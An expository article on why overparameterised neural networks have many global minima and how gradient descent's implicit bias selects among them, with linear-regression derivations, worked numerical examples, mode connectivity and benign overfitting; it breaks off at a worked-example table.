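# Multiple global minima and implicit bias in overparameterised neural networks

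## Fitting data with more parameters than examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output f(θ, x), such as a score for each thing the photograph might show, where θ is the list of all the weights. Training is a search for values of θ that make the outputs right on a collection of examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, and then many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. These settings can give different outputs for other inputs, and because they all fit the examples equally well, something other than the fit must determine which one training reaches.

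Researchers use the term implicit bias for whatever leads training to one solution that fits the data rather than another. It bears on the old puzzle of why networks with more parameters than training examples predict well at all, and on how much of a trained model comes from its data and how much comes from the training method.

### Training as a search for a minimum

The training set consists of N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, the correct answer for that input. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the training set. For numerical labels, the usual choice is squared error, the sum over all examples of ½(f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)², which is zero when every output equals its label and positive otherwise. A global minimum is a setting of the weights at which the loss is as low as it can be. If that lowest value is zero, the network reproduces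 every label exactly, and the setting is called an interpolating solution.

Gradient descent is the standard way to look for a minimum. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. From some initial weights θ₀, the procedure takes small steps the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The choice of θ₀ is called the initialisation. For the simplest models, θ₀ can be zero. In a network with several layers, starting at zero typically makes almost every slope zero too, so training would barely change the parameters. Practitioners therefore draw θ₀ at random. A random seed, a number given to the computer's random number generator, determines the draw.

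Whether the loss has one global minimum or many depends first on how the number of weights compares with the number of equations the network must satisfy. To fit N examples exactly, a network with q outputs and D weights must satisfy qN equations, one for each output on each example. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the problem overdetermined when D < qN. In that case, there is normally no exact fit and one best compromise, so the only question is whether training finds it. When D > qN, the problem is overparameterised, and infinitely many exact fits can exist. Some examples may repeat what others already imply, so the relevant count is the number of independent constraints, which can be smaller than qN.

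Networks that fit their training data perfectly can differ widely in their accuracy on new data, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Fitting ten outputs for each image gives 500,000 equations, and one of their networks, a small version of the Inception design, had 1,649,402 weights. Trained without explicit regularisation, this network classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of unseen test images. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy was again 100% on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. A plainer network with three hidden layers and 1,735,178 weights also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it classified only 52.39% of the test images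 correctly.

Their paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images including the test set, each made up of 3,072 numbers, so about 123,000 weights are enough to give every training image its true label and every test image a wrong one. Under squared error, such a network is a global minimum of the training loss, with the same loss as any useful model that fits the training labels exactly. In practice, gradient descent on the training images does not find networks that do this badly on the test images, and the training loss alone cannot explain why.

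Definitions of "implicit bias" vary slightly. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, define it as the global minimum that a common optimisation algorithm reaches in the limit. Chemnitz and colleagues define it as the tendency of an algorithm to find global minima that predict well on new inputs. The first definition is safer, because how well a minimum predicts depends on the task as well as the algorithm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against reading the term as a guarantee of good prediction. To describe mathematically which minimum training reaches, Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, seeks a function R(θ) such that training ends at the global minimum with the smallest R, as if R had been added to the loss to break ties. No such R is known for most networks,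 but one is easy to find for linear regression.

### Linear regression: the nearest solution

A linear model with weight vector θ predicts θᵀx, the sum of the d entries of its input x, each multiplied by its weight. If the n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the labels form a vector y, the predictions on the training set are Xθ, the loss is ½‖Xθ − y‖², and the interpolating solutions are the solutions of Xθ = y. We assume that n is smaller than d and that no training input is a linear combination of the others.

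If θ solves the equations and Xz = 0, then θ + z solves them too. The vectors z that satisfy Xz = 0 are orthogonal to every training input and form the (d − n)-dimensional null space of the design matrix X. The training data therefore determine the weights "only up to the null space of the design matrix" (*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, 2026).

Now look at the gradient:

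∇L(θ) = Xᵀ(Xθ − y) = Σᵢ (θᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. Any θ can be split into a linear combination of training inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. Each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of training inputs, so the orthogonal part keeps its initial value throughout training.

That nearly settles where training ends. The vector of errors on the training set, e = Xθ − y, changes at each step by the rule

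eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηXXᵀ) eₜ

and it shrinks to zero provided η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The end point θ∞ therefore has two properties. It differs from θ₀ by a combination of training inputs, so θ∞ = θ₀ + Xᵀα for some vector α, and it fits the data, so Xθ∞ = y. Putting the former into the latter gives XXᵀα = y − Xθ₀, which has exactly one solution, and hence

θ∞ = θ₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ₀) = θ₀ + X⁺(y − Xθ₀)

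where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X.

This end point is also the interpolating solution nearest to the initial weights θ₀. Any other interpolating solution has the form θ∞ + z, where Xz = 0 and z ≠ 0. Since θ∞ − θ₀ is a combination of training inputs and z is orthogonal to all of them, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖θ∞ + z − θ₀‖² = ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖². So for linear regression, Vardi's tie-breaker is R(θ) = ‖θ − θ₀‖. When training starts from zero, the end point is the minimum-norm solution X⁺y, which has the smallest Euclidean norm of all interpolating solutions. Lai and colleagues credit the result to 1996 work by Engl and co-authors.

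Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out how little of the argument depends on the details. Squared error is not essential. Any loss that is lowest exactly when the prediction equals the label has the same global minima, and its gradient is still a combination of the training inputs. (The usual losses for classification have no attainable minimum and behave differently.)

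Using mini-batches does not change the end point either. Large networks are almost always trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is the same sum with some terms left out, so it is still a combination of training inputs. Momentum, a common way to speed up training, adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and that step was also such a combination. In both cases the orthogonal part of θ never changes, so a run from a given start can reach zero loss at only one point. Step size, batch size and momentum affect the run's path, its speed and whether it converges at all, but they do not change that point. Gunasekar and colleagues state the momentum result for a start at zero, but the argument works from any start if the first step includes no earlier momentum.

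A step in a new direction would change the end point. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix, as some optimisers do, can have that effect. So can weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, including the orthogonal part that the data don't affect.

### A worked example

The smallest case that shows all this has one training example and two weights. The input is x = (1, 2) and the label is y = 5, so the interpolating solutions form the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 in the plane. The direction (2, −1) is orthogonal to the input.

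With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent from (0, 0) begins with a prediction of 0, an error of −5 and a gradient of −5 times (1, 2). The first step reaches (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, and the second reaches (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. Each step halves the error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). From (3, 0), the initial prediction is 3 and the error is −2. The weights move through (3.2, 0.4) and (3.3, 0.6) towards (3.4, 0.8). The formula gives the same end points directly. Here X⁺ is (1, 2) divided by 5, so the end point from (3, 0) is (3, 0) + (2/5)(1, 2) = (3.4, 0.8).

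| | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | (1, 2) | (3.4, 0.8) |
| Prediction on (1, 2), the training input | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction on (2, 4) | 10 | 10 |
| Prediction on (2, −1) | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction on (1, 0) | 1 | 3.4 |

Both models have zero loss. They agree on (2, 4) because it is twice the training input, so a linear model that outputs 5 on (1, 2) must output 10 on (2, 4). Training did not change their predictions on (2, −1), which is orthogonal to the training input, so they still predict 0 and 6 there, as they did before the first step. The input (1, 0) equals 0.2 × (1, 2) + 0.4 × (2, −1). The training example fixes the first term's contribution to the prediction at 0.2 × 5 = 1. The initial weights determine the second term's contribution, which is 0.4 × 0 = 0 in one run and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 in the other. With suitable initial weights, a model trained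 on this example can therefore make any prediction on (1, 0).

More data narrow the set of global minima only if they add a new constraint on the weights. Adding the example (2, 4) with label 10 changes nothing, and neither would adding a thousand other multiples of (1, 2) with consistent labels. Adding (1, 0) with label 1 leaves a single global minimum, at weights (1, 2), which training then reaches from any starting point.

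Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent, also removes the ambiguity by giving the loss a unique minimum, even with one training example. For λ = 0.1 the minimum is at about (0.98, 1.96) wherever training starts, and the prediction there is about 4.90 rather than the label of 5. As λ shrinks towards zero, this minimum approaches (1, 2). Zhao proves that in linear regression generally, the solution under a vanishing penalty is the minimum-norm solution, the same one that gradient descent reaches from zero with no penalty. The two can differ when gradient descent starts elsewhere. From (3, 0), for example, unpenalised training still goes to (3.4, 0.8).

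Networks are not linear in their weights, and the rule for linear models weakens even for a single neuron. The most common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights w outputs max{0, wᵀx} on input x. If wᵀx is negative for an example, the output is zero and the example contributes nothing to the gradient, so which examples affect training depends on the current weights. The part of w orthogonal to the training examples still never changes, but the rest of the argument fails because training may now be able to reach several weight vectors that minimise the loss.

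How much this matters depends on the data. According to Lai and colleagues, a 2021 result by Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir shows that in the worst case no general tie-breaker exists even for a single ReLU neuron. The only guarantee is that the end point lies at most twice as far from the start as the nearest solution does. Much stronger guarantees are possible for typical high-dimensional data. Lai and colleagues study models of one or two ReLU neurons with random inputs and find that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution. For n examples with d independent entries of equal, unit variance, the gap between the two solutions is of order √(n/d). They bound this gap from below as well as from above, so the solutions are very close but not identical.

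### Three senses of "determined by the data"

Learning theory describes a learning algorithm as a function that takes a training set and returns a model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, observe that the instruction "return the model with the lowest training error" does not yet define such a function. Somebody has to choose the class of models to search, and several models in that class may tie for the lowest error. In deep learning the optimiser breaks the tie. A fuller description of a trained model therefore has more arguments:

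trained model = A(data, architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters, seed)

The architecture is the form of the function f. The optimiser is the rule for taking steps. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the typical size of the initial weights. The seed fixes the random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. Together, the five arguments determine the result, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware, as the inputs to any computer program do. The claim that the data determine the model becomes interesting when one keeps the data fixed, varies another argument and asks what stays the same.

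The strictest answer is that the weights remain the same. In the worked example they do not, because two starting points gave two different weight vectors. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, also changes θ, but it leaves every output the same.

For users of the model, whether solutions make the same predictions on every input matters more than whether they have the same weights. In linear regression the two conditions are equivalent, because the predictions on (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two weights. In networks, different weights can give the same predictions. Solutions can also agree on some inputs and differ on others. In the example, the data determine the prediction only on multiples of (1, 2).

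The loosest sense concerns the distribution of models over many runs, which may stay fixed even though individual models differ from seed to seed. Suppose the two initial weights in the example, a and b, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The trained model's prediction on (1, 0) is then 1 + 0.4(2a − b), which is normally distributed with variance 0.8σ² and mean 1, the same value that the minimum-norm solution predicts. For σ = 1, about two thirds of the runs predict a value between 0.1 and 1.9. Chemnitz and colleagues likewise treat the end point of gradient descent on overparameterised networks as a random variable whose randomness comes from the initial weights. They add that one should no longer expect a positive probability of hitting any single minimum exactly, because the minima form a continuum.

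If every training run gives the same weights, every run also gives the same predictions, and the distribution of predictions over seeds is then fixed. The converses are false, because different weights can give the same predictions, and a fixed distribution can include many models that disagree. The claim that the data determine this distribution can also be trivial. Once the architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters are fixed, the distribution over seeds follows from the data by definition. In the example, it also depends on σ, which a person chooses. The claim is informative when somebody can compute the distribution without running the training, or when the claim still holds after a change to the architecture, optimiser or hyperparameters.

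*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to estimate the effect of removing a training example, cites four papers for the statement that overparameterised networks have multiple global optima and that the details of optimisation decide which one training reaches. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that very wide networks train almost like linear models, and that the spread of their predictions over random starts can be computed. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses the training data to calculate how fast a wide two-layer network learns and to bound its error on new inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019)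 establishes when the minimum-norm solution predicts well despite fitting noisy labels exactly. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) calculates how a different optimiser leads to a different interpolating solution and when that solution predicts better.

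## The set of global minima of a neural network

In linear regression, the interpolating solutions form a flat set, such as the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 in the worked example. For a neural network, the set is usually curved and may consist of separate pieces. Cooper proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) that its dimension can still be found by comparing the number of weights with the number of constraints.

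### Counting constraints

Suppose a network has D weights and N training examples with one numerical label each, and D > N. Fitting the first example exactly is one equation, f(θ, x₁) = y₁, in D unknowns. Its solutions normally form a surface of dimension D − 1, just as one equation in three-dimensional space normally describes a two-dimensional surface. Each further example normally removes one more dimension, so the weights that fit all N examples form a set of dimension D − N, or D − qN if the network has q outputs. (Cooper writes n for the number of weights and d for the number of examples, so the dimension in the paper is n − d.)

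The theorem makes "normally" precise. It applies to any architecture whose outputs depend smoothly on the weights, and it assumes distinct training inputs and squared-error loss. Cooper collects the errors into one function H(θ) = (f(θ, x₁) − y₁, …, f(θ, x_N) − y_N), which equals 0 exactly on the zero-loss set. The derivatives of H with respect to the weights form an N × D matrix J. If J has rank N at every zero-loss point, small changes to the weights can move the N outputs in any combination, and the implicit function theorem then guarantees that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension D − N. The rank can drop for particular labels, but by Sard's theorem these have total volume zero among all possible labels, so an arbitrarily small change to the labels removes the problem.

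The zero-loss set of a network with two weights and output θ₁θ₂x can be smooth or non-smooth, depending on the label. Chemnitz and colleagues use this network with a single example, x = 1 and y = 1. The zero-loss set is then the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = 1, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1 and two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. If the label is 0 instead, the set consists of the two coordinate axes and is not smooth where they cross. Changing the label to 0.001 makes the set a hyperbola again.

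The set could also be empty, because a network may be unable to fit its data however many weights it has. Cooper shows that an exact fit exists if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and the activation function is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. With one hidden layer, the construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the projected points. In order along the line, the first example then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so we can solve for the output weights one at a time, whatever the labels are. Practical networks are far narrower, but their set of global minima also has dimension D − qN whenever an exact fit exists.

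The dimension also determines how many directions are flat at a global minimum. The Hessian, the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss ½‖H(θ)‖², equals JᵀJ wherever the errors are zero. It has N positive eigenvalues and D − N zero ones, so the loss rises in N directions and is flat, to second order, in the others. Cooper notes that earlier numerical work on trained networks found roughly this pattern, with most eigenvalues close to zero.

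### Different weights, same function

Moving along the zero-loss set does not always change what the network computes. Take the training example from the linear case, x = (1, 2) with label 5, and fit it with one ReLU unit whose output is multiplied by a further weight a:

f(x) = a · max{0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂}

This network has three weights and one constraint, so the zero-loss set has dimension two. The ReLU is not smooth at zero, but this does not affect the dimension because the unit must be active to output 5.

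| a | (w₁, w₂) | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 |

The settings with w = (1, 2) and w = (0.5, 1) compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels the change. This rescaling accounts for one of the two dimensions. Moving in the other dimension shifts the product a·w along the line from the linear example and changes the prediction on (1, 0).

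With two or more hidden units, reordering them also preserves the function. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, and each generally gives a separate copy of every solution. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists further symmetries in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For example, an attention head uses the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M leaves that product unchanged. If queries and keys have 64 entries each, this gives 4,096 dimensions of freedom per head, although some ways of encoding word positions allow fewer.

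These symmetries may explain only a small part of a large network's zero-loss set. The plainer network of Zhang and colleagues had 1,735,178 weights and three hidden layers of 512 units each. If it can fit all 500,000 outputs exactly under squared error, the set of exact fits has dimension 1,235,178, and rescaling its units accounts for 1,536 of those dimensions. Moving along most of the remaining dimensions can change the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set.

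Some weight changes leave a network's outputs unchanged on the inputs it receives but alter them greatly on other inputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers whose inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Weight changes orthogonal to that subspace do not affect the layer's outputs on those inputs, like changes along null-space directions in linear regression. Engineers can prevent exact reordering of neurons by fixing some weights at random constants, but Bürgin and colleagues show that many nearly equivalent solutions can remain.

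### Global minima that predict badly

Zhang and colleagues fit random labels perfectly, which shows how little the training data restrict these networks. They did not adjust any settings for these labels, and training converged quickly once the fit had begun. When they randomised only some of the labels, the error on new images rose towards the level of guessing as the share of random labels approached one. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the perfect fit to random labels troubled learning theorists because training would have left a high error on those labels if it could effectively reach only simple models.

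These networks fit other labels, so they are not global minima for the true labels. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, looked for bad global minima for the true labels. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these copies, then trained it on the original images with the true labels. They also trained networks on the true labels from an ordinary random start.

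The results below are test accuracies for ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row.

| Training on the true labels | From a random start | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
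| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Under plain training, networks from both starting points classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on new images differed by 29 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the largest gap was about 40 points. The networks trained first on random labels moved a distance of only about 0.21 times the size of their final weights during the second stage of training, compared with about 0.95 times for networks from a random start. This resembles linear regression, where gradient descent goes to the solution nearest to its starting point.

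Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters more than researchers had thought, because it lets training escape from bad regions. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can predict well without it, because Zhang's networks started from ordinary random weights. Two of the three remedies also change the loss. Data augmentation adds constraints by training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, and weight decay adds a penalty. Momentum does not alter the loss and could not have changed the end point in linear regression, yet here it raised accuracy from 56.0% to 89.0% on its own.

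Larger steps may be the reason. At the same learning rate, the momentum of 0.9 used here makes steps in a steady direction about ten times as long. Liu and colleagues note that training with an unusually large learning rate might escape a bad start. Chemnitz and colleagues explain that gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a global minimum only if no eigenvalue of the Hessian there exceeds 2/η. If one does, the steps overshoot and the weights move away.

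For the network with one ReLU unit, the largest eigenvalue is 25/a² + 5a², which equals 30 at a = 1 and 26.25 at a = 2. With η = 0.07 the limit is about 28.6, so gradient descent can settle at a = 2 with w = (0.5, 1) but not at a = 1 with w = (1, 2), even though both settings compute the same function. Flatness can therefore differ between minima that make the same predictions. Researchers often associate flat minima with good predictions, and in larger networks flatness may well vary with the function too.

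*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels before training on fresh images helped in some settings and hurt in others. The harm that Liu and colleagues found may therefore depend on their procedure, which retrained the network on the same images with conflicting labels.

### Paths between minima

Two training runs usually end at different points. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found that curved paths often connect such points with little increase in loss, a property called mode connectivity. Proofs that all global minima are connected need strong assumptions, according to Cooper's *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020). Several of these proofs require layers with more units than there are training examples.

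A stricter test uses the straight line between two sets of weights, θ_a and θ_b. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

B = max over λ in [0, 1] of L(λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θ_a) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)]

If B is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, but they can still make different predictions. In overparameterised linear regression, the barrier between any two global minima is exactly zero, yet in the worked example their predictions on (1, 0) can be any two numbers.

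Reordering hidden units can create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit with a = 1 and w = (1, 2) and a second with all its weights at zero. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks output 5 on the input (1, 2). Averaging their weights gives a network with two units that each have a = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 1), and this network outputs 2.5 on the same input.

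In 2022 Rahim Entezari and co-authors conjectured that the order of hidden units accounts for most of the barrier between trained networks in practice. They proposed that if the networks are wide enough, reordering the hidden units of one can almost remove the barrier to another. Once their units are matched, minima that look far apart would lie in a single low-loss region. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that suitable reordering connects all zero-loss points in linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices and at least two units in each hidden layer. However, that result concerns curved paths, and the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from experiments.

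Those experiments needed very wide networks at first. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that Samuel Ainsworth and co-authors (2023) had to widen ResNet-20 32-fold and VGG-16 fourfold before matching removed most of the barrier on CIFAR-10. Li and Shen have since matched transformers by using more of the transformers' symmetries and adjusting both networks instead of one. The barriers were near zero for language models with 160 million weights and small for models with billions. Li and Shen chose the adjustments by minimising the loss along the line, a more powerful search than comparing weights alone. Each adjustment preserves its network's function, so the low-loss line connects equivalent versions of the original models.

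The results of Ito and colleagues complicate the explanation. They averaged very wide networks without matching the units at all and lost little accuracy. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, averaging cost 2.7 percentage points without matching and 5.1 with it. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the costs were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These figures varied considerably between repetitions, so they do not establish that matching hurts, but they do show that two networks can have a small barrier without sharing an order of units. (The loss barrier came close to zero only after Ito and colleagues rescaled the averaged network's outputs.)

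Their explanation is that the averaged network acts like an ensemble, a combination of models that averages their outputs. When the weight matrices have low rank, the two networks interfere little, and each layer of the averaged network produces roughly the sum of their two outputs, scaled down. A small barrier between low-rank networks may therefore come from two different functions combining well, so it is poor evidence that both runs found the same function. With weaker weight decay, the rank rises and the effect disappears.

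Fine-tuned language models provide evidence against a single region. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) describes text classifiers trained with identical procedures, some of which became trapped in separate regions and grew more disconnected from the others as training continued. A model's region correlated with how it handled unfamiliar sentences. Reordering of units is unlikely to explain the barriers between regions, because runs fine-tuned from the same model start with their units in the same order.

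### Limits of the picture

Cooper's theorem does not apply directly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With labels y of 1 or −1 and a score s for each example, the cross-entropy loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the examples. If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its output weights by a number above one moves every score further from zero and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so there is no global minimum at finite weights. The question is then which direction the weights grow in and how large a margin that direction gives. Liu and colleagues count any network that fits every training label as a global minimum, which is a looser criterion than the lowest possible loss.

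Weight decay changes which weights are global minima. In the network with one ReLU unit, a vanishingly small penalty on the squared weights selects a ≈ 1.50 and w ≈ (0.67, 1.34). With these weights, the network gives the same outputs on (1, 0) and (1, 2) as the minimum-norm linear solution. Wider networks keep many equivalent minima even with this penalty, because it does not depend on the order of the units. Two units pointing in the same direction can also split their combined output in any proportion without increasing the penalty.

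Training may also fail to reach a global minimum. If the single ReLU unit starts inactive on the training example, it never changes and the loss stays at 12.5. With m such units and initial weights drawn symmetrically around zero, the chance that all start inactive is 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a thousand for ten units. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) contains a related result for classification. On one family of problems, a small ReLU network is likely to end in a local minimum that is not global, while a sufficiently large one is likely to reach a global minimum.

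Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, show that when no exact fit exists, the probability that training a two-layer ReLU network misses every global minimum tends to one as the width grows. A wider network is more likely to have at least one unit that starts inactive on all inputs and stays that way, and a network with such a unit cannot be optimal if another active unit would reduce the error. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, extend the result to deep networks and finite data sets under the same assumption. These results do not cover the interpolating networks considered here, which can fit the data perfectly and still have unused units. Even where the results apply, training may end at a loss only slightly above the lowest.

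*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that training can fail even when the network is overparameterised. When a two-layer ReLU network starts with very small weights, its units turn towards a few directions before they have grown enough to affect the output. On a simple data set constructed in the paper, these directions are too few to fit every example, so training converges to a loss above zero however many units the network has. Very wide networks with larger initial weights provably reach a global minimum, but their weights barely change during training.

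## When fitting noisy data exactly still predicts well: Bartlett et al.

A model with zero training loss reproduces any wrong labels in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fitted partly random labels perfectly and still classified new images reasonably well. Statisticians had long expected such models to predict badly. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which Bartlett and colleagues quote, described exact fits as "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

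Bartlett and colleagues use the term benign overfitting for a perfect fit to noisy labels that still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. They work out when this happens in linear regression, for the minimum-norm solution that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

### Signal, noise and excess risk

Each input x is now a random vector of p numbers with mean zero, and p exceeds the number of training examples n. The label is y = xᵀθ* + ε, where θ* holds the weights of the best linear predictor and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The covariance matrix E[xxᵀ] describes how the inputs vary. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, with λ₁ the largest. The excess risk of a weight vector θ is its expected squared error on new examples minus that of θ*. If the weights are expressed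 along the eigenvectors, it equals

R(θ) = Σᵢ λᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

A wrong weight therefore costs little in a direction where the inputs hardly vary.

The minimum-norm solution is θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Substituting y = Xθ* + ε, with ε now the vector of all n noise values, gives

θ̂ − θ* = −(I − P)θ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

where P projects onto the linear combinations of training inputs. The term with θ* is the signal that training misses because it is orthogonal to every training input. The term with ε is the set of extra weights that reproduce the noise. Averaged over the noise, the excess risk is the sum of what these two errors cost separately.

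### Effective ranks and the bounds

The damage from the noise depends on how many directions of low variance there are and how equal their variances are. Bartlett and colleagues measure this with two effective ranks, which describe the eigenvalues that remain after the k largest:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the m remaining eigenvalues are equal, both effective ranks are m. Both are smaller when the eigenvalues differ. For example, the five eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give r₀ = 2 and R₀ = 3.2. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

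The threshold k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1 that depends only on the shape of the inputs' distribution. It separates k* important directions from a tail of many directions with low variance. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², so overfitting does harm. Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ,

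R(θ̂) ≤ c‖θ*‖²λ₁ · max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

and on average

E R(θ̂) ≥ (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_k*)

Here c is another constant, and σ_y² bounds the spread of the noise, much as σ² does.

The term with θ* bounds the error from the missed signal. It is small if the total variance of the inputs, relative to λ₁, is small compared with n. The ratio k*/n measures the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples, and n/R_k* measures the error from fitting the remaining noise in the tail. Both ratios appear in the upper and lower bounds, so they must be small for overfitting to be benign. R_k* cannot exceed the number of directions in the tail, so p must be much larger than n. The upper and lower bounds on the error from the missed signal match less closely, and the constants are too loose for exact predictions.

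### Where the noise goes

Suppose the tail has m directions, each with a small variance v. The tail part of a training input then has squared length about mv, while the tail parts of two different inputs typically have an inner product of size about v√m. When m is large, the tail parts are therefore almost perpendicular, so each training example has a direction that the others barely share.

The model can fit a noise value e on one example by adding e/(mv) times that example's tail part to its weights. This changes the prediction on that example by e and hardly affects the other training examples. On a new input, the change is typically about e/√m. The contributions from n noise values have random signs, so their variances add to about nσ²/m, which is the n/R_k* term. With 10,000 tail directions, a noise value of 1 typically changes a new prediction by 0.01, and 100 such values together change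 it by about 0.1.

The tail also affects how the model learns the important directions. Let X_S be the part of X that lies in those directions. Since the tail contributes about mv times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, the weights there are approximately

X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + mvI)⁻¹y

This is the formula for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared-norm penalty, here of strength λ = mv. In the important directions, the minimum-norm solution therefore behaves like a regularised model that does not fit the noise exactly, while the tail fits the residual. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, base their analysis on the same split between a part that estimates the signal and a part that absorbs the noise.

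### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, one eigenvalue of 1, and p − 1 equal eigenvalues that add up to 1. The constant b has no stated value, so let b = 2 for illustration. Then r₀ = 2, which is below bn = 200, while r₁ and R₁ both equal p − 1. Both values of p below make r₁ at least 200, so k* = 1.

| | p = 201 | p = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
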